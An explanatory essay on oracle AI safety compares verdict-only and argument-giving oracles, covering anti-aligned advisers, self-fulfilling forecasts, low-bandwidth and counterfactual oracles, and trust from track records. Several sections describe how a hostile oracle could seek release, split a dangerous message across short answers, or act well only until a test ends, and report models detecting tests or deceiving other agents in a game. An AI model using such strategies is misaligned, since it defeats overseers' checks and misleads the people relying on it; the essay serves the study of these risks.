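# Oracles that give only answers and oracles that give arguments: which is safer to consult

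## What are the two kinds of oracle, and what would make one safer?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It affects the world only through its listener, the person or program that consults it and decides what to do. A pocket calculator is an oracle for arithmetic, and a chess engine is one for a player who looks up a move. Researchers took up the idea because it seemed to offer a way to use a machine much smarter than its makers without letting it act on its own.

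A verdict-only oracle outputs just an answer, such as yes or no, a chess move or a number. An argument-giving oracle also gives reasons meant to support its answer. Those reasons may help a listener catch a wrong answer, but they may also persuade the listener to accept one, so it is not obvious which kind is safer to consult.

The LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle. They cautiously concluded that it would probably be safer than an AI free to act, though even this narrow approach ran into considerable difficulties. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted that a system could answer questions without having goals. He argued that a machine has to search a huge space of wrong answers for the few right ones, and that a system designed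 to answer correctly might therefore use all the computing power it could seize.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compared the oracle with the "genie", which carries out one command and waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims on its own. Katja Grace's reading notes on that chapter, *Superintelligence 15*, add that an oracle whose goals differ from its user's might still be useful, and that one that works as intended might still be misused. Part of the appeal of allowing only oracles is that the rule is simple. Steven Byrnes argued in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, a 2019 post he now considers dated, that outside auditors would have some chance of verifying a rule that AI may do nothing except put pixels on a screen.

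### From one bit to a proof

An oracle's answer can take many forms between a bare yes and a full argument, and a single chess position can illustrate them all. White has a king on b6 and a pawn on c6, Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d5, and it is White's turn. The position was thought to be a draw until Fernando Saavedra, a priest in late nineteenth-century Glasgow and not a strong player, found a win for White.

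| Form of output | What the listener would receive | What the listener could check |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | "Yes", to the question whether White can win | Nothing, short of solving the position |
| Choice from a list | The pawn move c7, out of five legal moves | Nothing until the game goes on |
| Probability | A 98% chance that White wins | Only the accuracy of many such forecasts |
| Move with principal variation | c7, with the best play for both sides after it | The moves shown, and any others the listener thinks of |
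| Page of prose | The plan, with its purpose explained | As much as the reader can follow |
| Dialogue | Replies to the listener's own objections | The branches the listener asks about |
| Machine-checkable proof | A White answer to every legal Black reply, down to a won ending | Everything, with a program that knows the rules |

The principal variation is the line of best play for both sides that a chess engine shows in support of its move. Here it runs 1.c7 Rd6+ 2.Kb5 Rd5+ 3.Kb4 Rd4+ 4.Kb3 Rd3+ 5.Kc2 Rd4 6.c8=R Ra4 7.Kb3. The white king moves down the board as the black rook keeps checking it. On move six the pawn reaches the last rank and becomes a rook, although a queen is stronger. White now threatens mate on the a-file, which Black can stop only with 6...Ra4. White's last move, 7.Kb3, attacks the black rook and threatens a different mate.

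There is also a good argument for the wrong answer, that the position is a draw. If the pawn becomes a queen, Black plays the rook to c4 with check. White has nothing better than to take the rook, and Black then has no legal move, so the game is drawn by stalemate. A listener who replays these moves will find no mistake but will still reach a false conclusion, because the argument leaves out the one promotion that wins. An argument can therefore mislead by omission even if everything it contains passes a check. A proof that the position is drawn would have to cover every move open to White, and it would fail at the promotion to a rook.

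The proof is by far the longest output in the table, but a listener who gives it to a checking program has to read only one bit, accepted or rejected. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses three such checkers: Lean for mathematics, Dafny for computer programs, and DRAT for certain problems in logic. Few everyday questions have a checker like these. A patient who asks whether to have an operation can get a verdict, a probability, an essay or a conversation, but not a proof that a machine could check.

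### Three dangers

An oracle that isn't trying to manipulate anyone can still give a wrong answer, and any reasons it gives will probably contain the same error.

An answer can also be chosen to mislead. An anti-aligned oracle wants the listener to fail and hides it. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training both friendly and anti-aligned chess advisers and leaving the player unsure which kind they have. It notes that an anti-aligned oracle can say anything a friendly one can. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a more dangerous oracle, one that is arbitrarily intelligent and has at least one possible output that would lead people to release it from confinement.

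An oracle's answer can also change what it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with fictional companies whose investors and customers react to the oracle's forecasts. Each company earns 70% of the profit it would have made had nobody seen a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast profit. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, the company earns 7.8, and the forecast is wrong. If the oracle forecasts 10.5, the company earns exactly 10.5. An oracle that is rewarded for accuracy and can work out the effect of its own forecast would therefore announce 10.5. Checking the answer is no defence, because it turns out to be right, and limiting the oracle to a short answer doesn't help either, because a single number produces the whole effect.

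A true and honest answer can also do harm if the wrong person reads it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study advice that a defender and an attacker can both see. In one of their games, a treasure lies in one of two places, and if both players pick the right place, they split it. With no advice, each player expects half the treasure. If advice, again a single bit, tells only the defender the location, the defender expects three quarters. If the attacker gets the same advice, each expects half again.

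### What "safer" means in numbers

Comparing the two designs requires measuring both how often the listener accepts a wrong answer, which researchers call over-reliance, and how often the listener rejects a right one. The first measure is not enough alone, because a listener who rejects every answer never accepts a wrong one but gets no use from the oracle.

Let *p* be the chance that the oracle is wrong, *a* the chance that the listener accepts a wrong answer, and *r* the chance that the listener rejects a right one. If acting on a wrong answer costs *H*, and rejecting a right one forgoes a benefit *B*, the expected loss from a consultation is

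*p · a · H + (1 − p) · r · B*.

Suppose, for illustration, that an oracle is wrong one time in ten, that following a wrong answer does harm *H*, and that following a right one brings benefit *B*. A listener who follows every answer given without reasons loses 0.1*H* on average. If reasons help the listener catch half of the wrong answers but also lead them to reject a tenth of the right ones, the average loss becomes 0.05*H* + 0.09*B*. With these numbers, the reasons are worth having only if *H* is more than 1.8 times *B*.

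An average of this kind can hide a disaster, because an oracle might answer a thousand routine questions honestly and then lie on the one that matters. Its average would look excellent until then. A third quantity is therefore the worst harm that a single consultation can do. This depends on both what the oracle can output and what the listener can do with it. A bad answer to someone running a power station can do far more harm than a bad move in a friendly chess game.

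The theory of interactive proofs has stricter versions of the two error rates. In it, a powerful "prover" tries to convince a weaker "verifier", and these correspond closely to an oracle and its listener. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability if the prover defends it honestly. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim with only a small, known probability, whatever the prover does. Shu and colleagues give the usual formal version, in which each error has a probability of at most one third. Repeating the interaction can reduce these probabilities.

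The phrase "whatever its author does" separates soundness from ordinary measures of over-reliance. Counting how often people accept a chatbot's mistakes measures their response to the mistakes it happens to make. That rate may be a poor guide to how they would respond to mistakes a hostile system chose because people would accept them.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the two ideas to a person reviewing the work of a large language model (LLM). In its example, a model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organizer asks about one speaker, Lee, and compares two entries with the records. Lee's keynote ends at 10:30, but Lee's panel begins at 10:15. The claim is false however eloquently the model defends it, because the outcome of the check depends on the times. An argument is checkable when the listener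 can test its steps like this, without trusting its author.

Completeness is hard to maintain. In the same example, the organizer may reject a sound schedule because an honest model cited the wrong record for a session that has no conflict, or because the organizer misread a correct one. Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. If a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each check, its chance of passing ten is about one in a thousand, but a true claim with a 98% chance of passing each check has only about an 82% chance of passing all ten. *Trust but Verify* (2026) adds that an AI verifier guarantees neither property, since it may reject good arguments and miss the flaws in bad ones when it is near the limit of its competence.

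Even with a perfect checker, completeness is still a problem because the oracle may fail to prove true claims. Shu and colleagues gave AI agents 100 true claims to prove to a formal verifier. GPT-5.6 Sol proved an average of 62 within the time and tool limits. A listener who accepted only formally verified claims would have rejected more than a third of these true claims.

### One adviser or two

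Outside formal proofs, most of the evidence on arguments comes from experiments in which a judge hears one or two advisers. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) introduced this set-up as a point of comparison. In a debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way of making AI safe, two advisers argue for opposing answers. The hope is that each will point out what the other leaves out, such as the promotion to a rook.

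How to interpret a judge's score depends on who picks the consultant's answer. In an assigned consultancy, the experimenter picks it and makes it the right answer half the time. In an open consultancy, the consultant picks it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. On those questions, a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 75% in an open consultancy and 50% in an assigned one. A judge who scored 65% would therefore have done better than by always agreeing in the assigned version, but worse in the open one.

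Asking a chatbot for advice is an open consultancy, while consulting an anti-aligned oracle is closer to an assigned consultancy in which the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer and the listener does not know it. Recchia and colleagues also point to Roger's harsher version of open consultancy, in which training rewards the adviser according to how strongly the evaluator believes what it says.

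### The case for each design

The argument for oracles that give only answers is that a hostile system could choose any further sentence for its effect on the reader. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) warns of answers that are hard to verify and that advance a plan the user knows nothing about, and it lists restricting the oracle to yes or no among the possible controls. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list of answers thought to be safe, follows the same reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a plausible explanation need not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe how the system actually reached its answer.

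The case for arguments is that someone who has only a verdict, and can't test it, must rely on the oracle's record. An anti-aligned oracle can maintain a good record for as long as that suits it, and may need only one wrong "yes" to achieve its aim. People may also reject good advice when it comes as a bare verdict. Before Saavedra found the win, a player told only that White wins would have had every reason to think the oracle had blundered. Seven moves settle the matter for anyone who can play them through and try the alternatives. This is true whether or not the explanation is faithful, because the moves work just the same if an engine found them by search or looked them up in a database.

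Both cases are right about some consultations. Which oracle is safer depends largely on whether the listener can check the reasons with less effort than it would take to find the answer, and whether they do check them rather than just being impressed. It also depends on whether a false answer can be given an argument that looks as good as the argument for the true one, as happened with the stalemate. What the listener knows about the oracle from other sources matters too, as does whether a wrong decision can be reversed. In the chess ending, the listener has a complete tree of replies and a program to check it, so the reasons are plainly worth having. The patient deciding on an operation has no way to test the claims in the page of prose, and good writing might make right and wrong answers easier to accept by the same amount. The patient would then reject fewer good answers but accept more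 bad ones, which is a bad trade if the operation can't be undone.

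## When should one follow an answer that comes without reasons?

A listener who gets only a verdict can't examine the case for it. They can go only by their estimate of how likely the oracle is to be friendly, how much harm a mistake would do, and the oracle's earlier answers.

### The chess proposal

In Miller and colleagues' chess proposal, the player knows the odds that the oracle is friendly or anti-aligned, but not which it is. Both kinds of oracle play far better than the player and the opponent, and at those odds ignoring all the advice is better than following all of it. The player can therefore benefit from the oracle only by telling some of the good advice from the bad.

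An oracle's message could be one suggested move, several moves, or moves with justifications, so the same set-up could compare oracles that give only answers with oracles that give arguments. The player, the opponent and the two oracles would all be AI programs. The player and the oracles would train together for millions of rounds, while the opponent would probably train separately, by playing against itself, so that it would not learn to allow for the oracles. To find out whether the player was listening, the experimenters would make it choose a move before it saw the advice, then let it play only that move or one the oracle had suggested. They would also look for the lowest probability of an oracle being friendly at which the player still listens to it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for oracle safety than one of 20%.

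An obvious blunder would expose the anti-aligned oracle, so it has to find moves that look good but fail a few moves later. If it gives too much good advice first, the player may reach a position they can win without further help. The best moves can look bizarre to a human, so the friendly oracle may have to recommend moves that the player can recognise as strong.

The 2020 proposal and its 2021 workshop version contained no results, and nobody appears to have published a trained pair of these oracles since. *Three-Body Alignment* (2026) cites the proposal, but its system explains chess moves in terms closer to a grandmaster's and has no hostile adviser. *The Point of No Return* (2026) is closer to the proposal, though it uses language models instead of chess engines. In one of its games, a guide who sees a whole maze recommends a single direction to an explorer who sees only part of it,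 and the explorer can accept or challenge the advice. In another, an investor can either follow an adviser who earns commission or get a second opinion and pay no commission. In *Deception Chess*, which a later section describes, people played the chess game with human advisers, some of whom lied.

### Four doors

Miller and colleagues also describe a case simple enough to solve by hand. A prize lies behind one of *N* doors. The oracle knows where the prize is and names a door. The listener doesn't know where it is and may open one door. Let *p* now be the probability that the oracle is friendly. A friendly oracle names the prize door, so following the advice wins with probability at least *p*, while guessing wins with probability 1/*N*. The listener should follow the advice whenever *p* is greater than 1/*N*.

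With four doors and a 40% chance that the oracle is friendly, following its answer wins 40% of the time and guessing wins 25%. The listener should follow even though the oracle is more likely to be an enemy than a friend, because an enemy can only lower the listener's chance of winning from 25% to zero.

A suspicious listener might instead pick one of the three doors the oracle did not name. This works only if the oracle is anti-aligned, and then only one time in three, so it wins 20% of the time. If *p* falls to 10%, this strategy wins 30% of the time and becomes the best choice, provided that the anti-aligned oracle always names an empty door.

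An anti-aligned oracle that expects this response would sometimes name the prize door. If it does so one time in six, the named door hides the prize with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6, which is 25%. Each of the other doors has the same probability, so the message doesn't help in choosing a door.

| What the listener does | *p* = 40% | *p* = 10%, enemy always names an empty door | *p* = 10%, enemy names the prize door one time in six |
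|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the named door | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Avoids the named door | 20% | 30% | 25% |

For any *p* below 1/*N*, the anti-aligned oracle does best by naming the prize door with probability (1/*N* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). This makes its message useless, but the oracle can't make a listener who knows *p* do worse than guessing. Economists have a similar but more general result. As *The Confidence Game* (2026) recounts, Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that as the interests of an informed sender and an uninformed receiver diverge, the sender's messages carry less information, eventually becoming "uninformative babbling".

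The guarantee depends on knowing *p*. A listener who believes *p* is 40% when it is really 10% will follow the advice and may win only 10% of the time, less than half as often as by guessing. In the chess proposal the experimenter announces the odds, but nobody can do that for a new and powerful AI system.

### When wrong answers cost more than right ones gain

The 1/*N* rule also depends on the wrong doors being merely empty. Let *B* be what the listener gains by following friendly advice, compared with deciding alone, and let *H* be what the listener loses by following hostile advice. Following pays on average if

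*p · B > (1 − p) · H*, or equivalently *p > H / (B + H)*.

In the four-door game, friendly advice raises the chance of winning by 75 percentage points and hostile advice lowers it by 25, so following the advice again helps on average if the oracle is more than 25% likely to be friendly. If the possible loss is 99 times the possible gain, the listener has to be more than 99% sure that the oracle is friendly.

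A listener with little to lose can be less careful. Miller and colleagues point out that a player in a nearly hopeless position would probably take advice even from a likely enemy. If the player has a 2% chance of winning alone and a 20% chance with friendly help, following the oracle's advice makes sense when the oracle is more than 10% likely to be friendly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that handing decisions to a capable but misaligned AI system can sometimes be better than handing them to a perfectly aligned one with limited reach.

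Fudenberg and Liang (2025) give a medical example in *Friend or Foe*. A risky treatment will help 40% of patients and fail for the rest. Each correct treatment scores 1 and each mistaken one scores −1, so a doctor who can't tell which patients it will help should treat nobody, for a score of 0. The doctor then gives an AI system a new attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment.

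In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the doctor gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the groups are the same, but the AI falsely reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the doctor already knew. The doctor treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient. If these were the only two possibilities, the doctor should rely on the AI only if it had more than a 60% chance of being friendly.

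Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the answer can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment, and the AI receives only an attribute that picks out 1% of patients, it can cause needless treatment for at most 1%. The limit also reduces how much a friendly AI can help, but a doctor can set it without knowing whether the AI is friendly.

### How an oracle could earn trust

If the listener consults the same oracle more than once, its early answers may reveal whether it is friendly or anti-aligned. Game theorists distinguish two stable outcomes. In a separating equilibrium, the two kinds of oracle behave differently, so the listener can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they behave alike, and the listener learns nothing about which kind it is consulting. Either kind can declare itself friendly, so a friendly oracle can distinguish itself only by doing something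 that an anti-aligned one could not or would not do.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a two-round game. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. In each round the oracle suggests a door and the listener opens one. If the chance of a friendly oracle isn't too low, the game has a separating equilibrium in which the friendly oracle names the great prize in the first round. The listener trusts the second suggestion after finding the great prize and otherwise ignores it.

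Suppose the prizes are worth 10 and 1. An anti-aligned oracle could win the listener's trust by naming the larger prize first, but it would give the listener 10 for the chance to deny them 1 later. It would never want to make that trade, so a good first answer gives the listener strong reason to trust the oracle.

A trap behind one of the empty doors would remove the separating equilibrium, even though it would change nothing about the first round itself. The trap does nothing if the listener opens that door first, but the listener loses 100 by opening it second. An anti-aligned oracle would give away 10 to inflict a loss of 100. If naming the great prize earned trust, it would name the great prize too, so finding the prize would no longer show that the oracle was friendly. The same is true of anything else a friendly oracle might do in the first round to earn trust.

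A good early answer is therefore evidence of friendliness only if giving it would set an enemy back more than the trust gained would help. Chess falls between the two games. Strong advice may leave the player in a position they can win without more help, which would set an enemy back, but one later blunder can still lose the game. In a consultation about a power station or a new virus, one bad answer could do more harm than all the earlier answers did good, as in the game with the trap.

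Listeners may also ignore a friendly oracle's good advice if they can't tell it from an enemy. *Four Bridges* (2026) placed language models in a game in which one agent knew that a room was deadly and the others did not. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 6% of runs when it was GPT-5.6 Terra, and in every run when it was Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.6. At least one uninformed agent entered the room in 94% of all runs. The rate was about the same when the informed agent honestly steered the others away without saying why, and differed only when it disclosed the danger. This suggests that an honest instruction may not be enough without reasons, but the models chose whether to disclose the danger, so this wasn't a controlled test of giving reasons.

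### What a track record can prove

Most people who rely on a bare verdict do so because the source has been right before. They can use that record to estimate how high the source's error rate could be. If an oracle's error rate is *e*, the chance that it gets *n* questions right in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *e* gives about 3/*n*. After 300 answers without an error, the listener can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. After 3,000, the bound falls to 0.1%.

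The bound holds only if the next question is like the earlier ones. A perfect record on chess openings wouldn't justify the same confidence about endgames. The bound is also meaningless if an anti-aligned oracle answers correctly until it gets a question important enough to lie about, because its reason for answering correctly no longer applies.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on this assumption. Its example is a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random 1% of the time, passing 1,000 tests would reduce the chance that the assistant was misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. If it misbehaved only once in 10,000 tasks, it would pass all the tests about 90% of the time, so passing them would reduce the chance only to about 47%.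 If it could recognise the tests and behaved well in all of them, the chance would stay at 50%.

People have already built machines designed to behave well only until testing ends. Kovařík and colleagues cite HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them several months after a firmware update. The delay made the change harder to detect.

One reply is to keep the oracle from knowing which question matters. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) proposes hiding from an AI system whether a task is real or a test. A misaligned system then has to either risk exposure in a test or behave well when the task is real. Fudenberg and Liang report that, with enough tests and a system that can't remember earlier ones, this gives the user the best achievable result.

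Suppose a listener mixes one real question with 99 whose answers they already know, checks those 99 answers first, and discards everything if any is a lie. An anti-aligned oracle that can't tell which question is real might falsify one answer at random, which would succeed one time in 100. If 100 separate copies each answer one question without knowing what the others did, each does best by lying 1% of the time. The chance that the real answer is false and all the others are true is then 0.01 × 0.99^99, or about 0.37%, so preventing the copies from coordinating cuts the risk by almost two thirds.

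The method needs 99 questions that look just like the real one and have known answers. That may be possible for chess moves or routine computer code. It is much harder for a question such as how to cure cancer, which the listener asks because nobody knows the answer. AI systems can also detect that they are being tested. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, in a biology test. The reasoning included a plan to give some wrong answers, then a suspicion that the situation was really a test of the model's ethics, and the model gave the right answers.

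### How people use track records

People learn from an adviser's record when they can see it. Jones, Wong and colleagues had students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5 (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026). In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 95% of students when it had been right all four times, 80% when it had been right half the time and 61% when it had been wrong all four times.

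When the model argued for a false answer after a perfect record, it persuaded students 96% of the time. That figure comes from only 24 students, on questions they had been unsure about, but it shows what an oracle could gain by being honest until the question that matters. In further experiments without feedback, the record made no reliable difference. Consistently wrong models persuaded people 48% of the time and consistently right ones 38%.

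These advisers gave arguments, but Jones and colleagues also tested static hints that stated only an answer. A good record did not increase persuasiveness significantly more for conversation than for the bare hints. The students were also poor at working out why an adviser had been wrong. After a run of false advice in the first experiment, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. A listener who assumes honest error may keep consulting an anti-aligned oracle on other subjects, expecting it to do better there.

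### Goldman's novice

Philosophers have studied the same problem with human advisers. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The experts may merely state their conclusions, or they may argue in front of the novice. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- the experts' arguments
- agreement from other experts
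- assessments of the experts by third parties, including their qualifications
- signs of interest or bias
- track records.

A verdict-only oracle removes the arguments from this list. Goldman thinks the loss may be smaller than it seems, because many statements in an expert's argument are "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot judge whether they are true. A novice might still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't, and take this as a sign of greater knowledge. Goldman warns that an expert who is merely quick and polished can give the same impression.

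Agreement from other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, Goldman argues, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. The same reasoning applies to asking ten copies of one oracle if they would all make the same mistake. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about independence holds in general. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further, arguing for giving up the problem as Goldman framed it.

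Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence, and explains how a novice can check them. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can tell that the car now runs. Success is especially impressive when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one effective medicine from tens of thousands, because luck is then an unlikely explanation.

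This is a good way to establish that someone has knowledge, but with an oracle that may be anti-aligned, knowledge isn't in doubt. Both chess advisers are experts, and the hostile one needs its expertise to find moves that fail only later. The listener needs something closer to Goldman's evidence about interests. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can often find out who paid for a study, but an oracle's aims are much harder to discover, and either an aligned or an anti-aligned oracle could give a long run of correct answers.

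## How much harm can a very short answer do?

A listener who can't discover an oracle's aims can still limit what it can output. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle must pick every answer from a short list. Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, may answer at any length but earns a reward only when nobody reads the answer. Both designs are meant to work even for the arbitrarily intelligent oracle described in the first section, which would get its highest possible reward if people released it.

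### A fixed list of answers

The designers of a low-bandwidth oracle write a list of permitted answers, leaving out any that might lead to the oracle's release. One way to do this is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The oracle picks an answer, people act on it, and the results show how good it was. The oracle then receives its reward, and the episode ends before anyone asks another question.

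In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, someone asks an oracle which company's shares will do best over the next week. The oracle picks a name from a list of companies, and its reward depends on where that company finishes. With 32 companies, it earns 1 for naming the winner, 30/31 for the runner-up, and 0 for the company that comes last. The oracle gives no reasons, so it has no room to flatter or frighten the listener.

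The design needs both the list and the early end to the reward. Without the list, the oracle could send the dangerous message in its first answer. If its reward also depended on later questions, it could spread the message over many answers from the list. An oracle that answers one yes-or-no question a day can send any of 1,024 messages in ten days, and any of about a billion in thirty.

Using two oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Together the oracles would choose from 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, some of which may be dangerous even though each half is safe on its own. If the designers can't score the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous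 message and gain from the release that follows.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking the first answer, rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before consulting the second. An engineer looking for a leak could confirm which half of the pipeline it is in before asking which quarter, but someone trying to open a combination lock has no way to check the first few digits before asking for the rest. Short answers can also combine to help the listener, as in the proofs built from one-bit replies that a later section describes.

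Any estimate of how short a dangerous message can be is a guess, and even a one-bit answer can decide whether people switch on a new and powerful machine.

### Answers that make themselves true

People read every answer a low-bandwidth oracle gives, so the answers can change the events they describe. In the first section's example of a company's profit, only one forecast would come true. An oracle that kept revising its forecast to match the result would gradually raise it towards that figure.

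Sometimes any one of several answers would come true if the oracle gave it. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper's AI system that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the example's formula for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once published.

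Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can encourage honesty when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Under a proper scoring rule, such a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true beliefs. One such rule counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and penalises the forecaster by the square of the error. A forecast has no effect on the rain, so if the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

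A forecast of a bank run does affect the outcome. Applying the same penalty to the bank example gives these results:

| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecast with the lowest penalty is 100%. It is slightly wrong, but it makes the outcome so predictable that it scores better than the forecasts that come exactly true. An oracle that searched for the best expected score would announce that a bank run is certain and very probably cause one, with a single number and no hostility to the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing the scoring rule can't remove the problem in general, because for every strictly proper rule there are situations in which only one forecast would come true and a different one scores better.

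Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking a low-bandwidth oracle only questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still best when people read its reply. Suppose that without a recommendation, company A's shares would rise by 5% and company B's by 3%. If a recommendation adds one percentage point, naming B raises its gain only to 4%, so A remains the right answer. If a recommendation adds four points, naming B raises its gain to 7%, and the oracle will be right whichever company it names, because its answer determines which one gains more.

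Other questions have no answer that would come true. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. A high forecast will be wrong because it triggers distancing, and a low one will be wrong because it doesn't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a separate forecast for each action can solve this. For example, "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials decide.

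However, separate forecasts give the oracle a new way to steer the listener. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one option has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it is honest, the listener chooses the first option, and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives the first option a 20% chance, the listener chooses the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The listener never tries the first option, so the lie is not discovered. Hudson proves that scoring two forecasters against each other removes this incentive, since an easier prediction helps both equally.

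### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle deals with the incentive directly. After the oracle answers, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. In that case, an automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule and rewards the oracle. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

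The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it would gain nothing by writing one that manipulates readers. Its answer also can't affect the outcome in that case, so the scoring rule works as it does for rain forecasts. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn between 0 and 25 without a forecast. The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not when investors and customers saw the forecasts. Published forecasts raised profits by the formula given in the first section, so every company's profit would be 30% above a perfectly trained network's forecast. Such a simple network could hardly have tried to manipulate anyone, so the experiment shows how the two situations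 differ but doesn't test whether the design would restrain a hostile oracle.

The answers can be long, because this design's safety comes from incentives rather than brevity. The oracle could forecast a thousand prices at once, for example. But an automatic system has to score each answer, and it can score few arguments. A program can check a formal proof, while people would have to read most other arguments to judge whether they were sound, and the design forbids that during an erasure.

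Another possibility is to have the oracle predict an argument that people would write themselves. In a 2019 post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask either kind of oracle. Wei Dai proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best future posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. After an erasure, researchers would write their posts as usual, and a program would compare them with the prediction. Without an erasure, readers would get arguments like those people would have written anyway, but sooner. Dai pointed out that if the program were itself a machine-learning model, the oracle might find text that fooled it.

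*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) reports that Dai won the prize for the counterfactual oracle and shared the low-bandwidth prize with another entrant, William_S. William_S proposed that the oracle criticise a plan by choosing from a list of possible lines of criticism. This falls between a verdict and an argument, because the oracle only indicates where to look for a problem and the listener has to work out whether there is one.

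### Objections to the counterfactual oracle

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes "the wrong world", because in the listener's world people do read the answer. This matters little if the answer has almost no effect on events. A counterfactual answer can even be an advantage when it is a warning, because officials deciding whether to act need to know what would happen if they didn't. But someone who wants to know what will happen once people have read the forecast needs a different answer.

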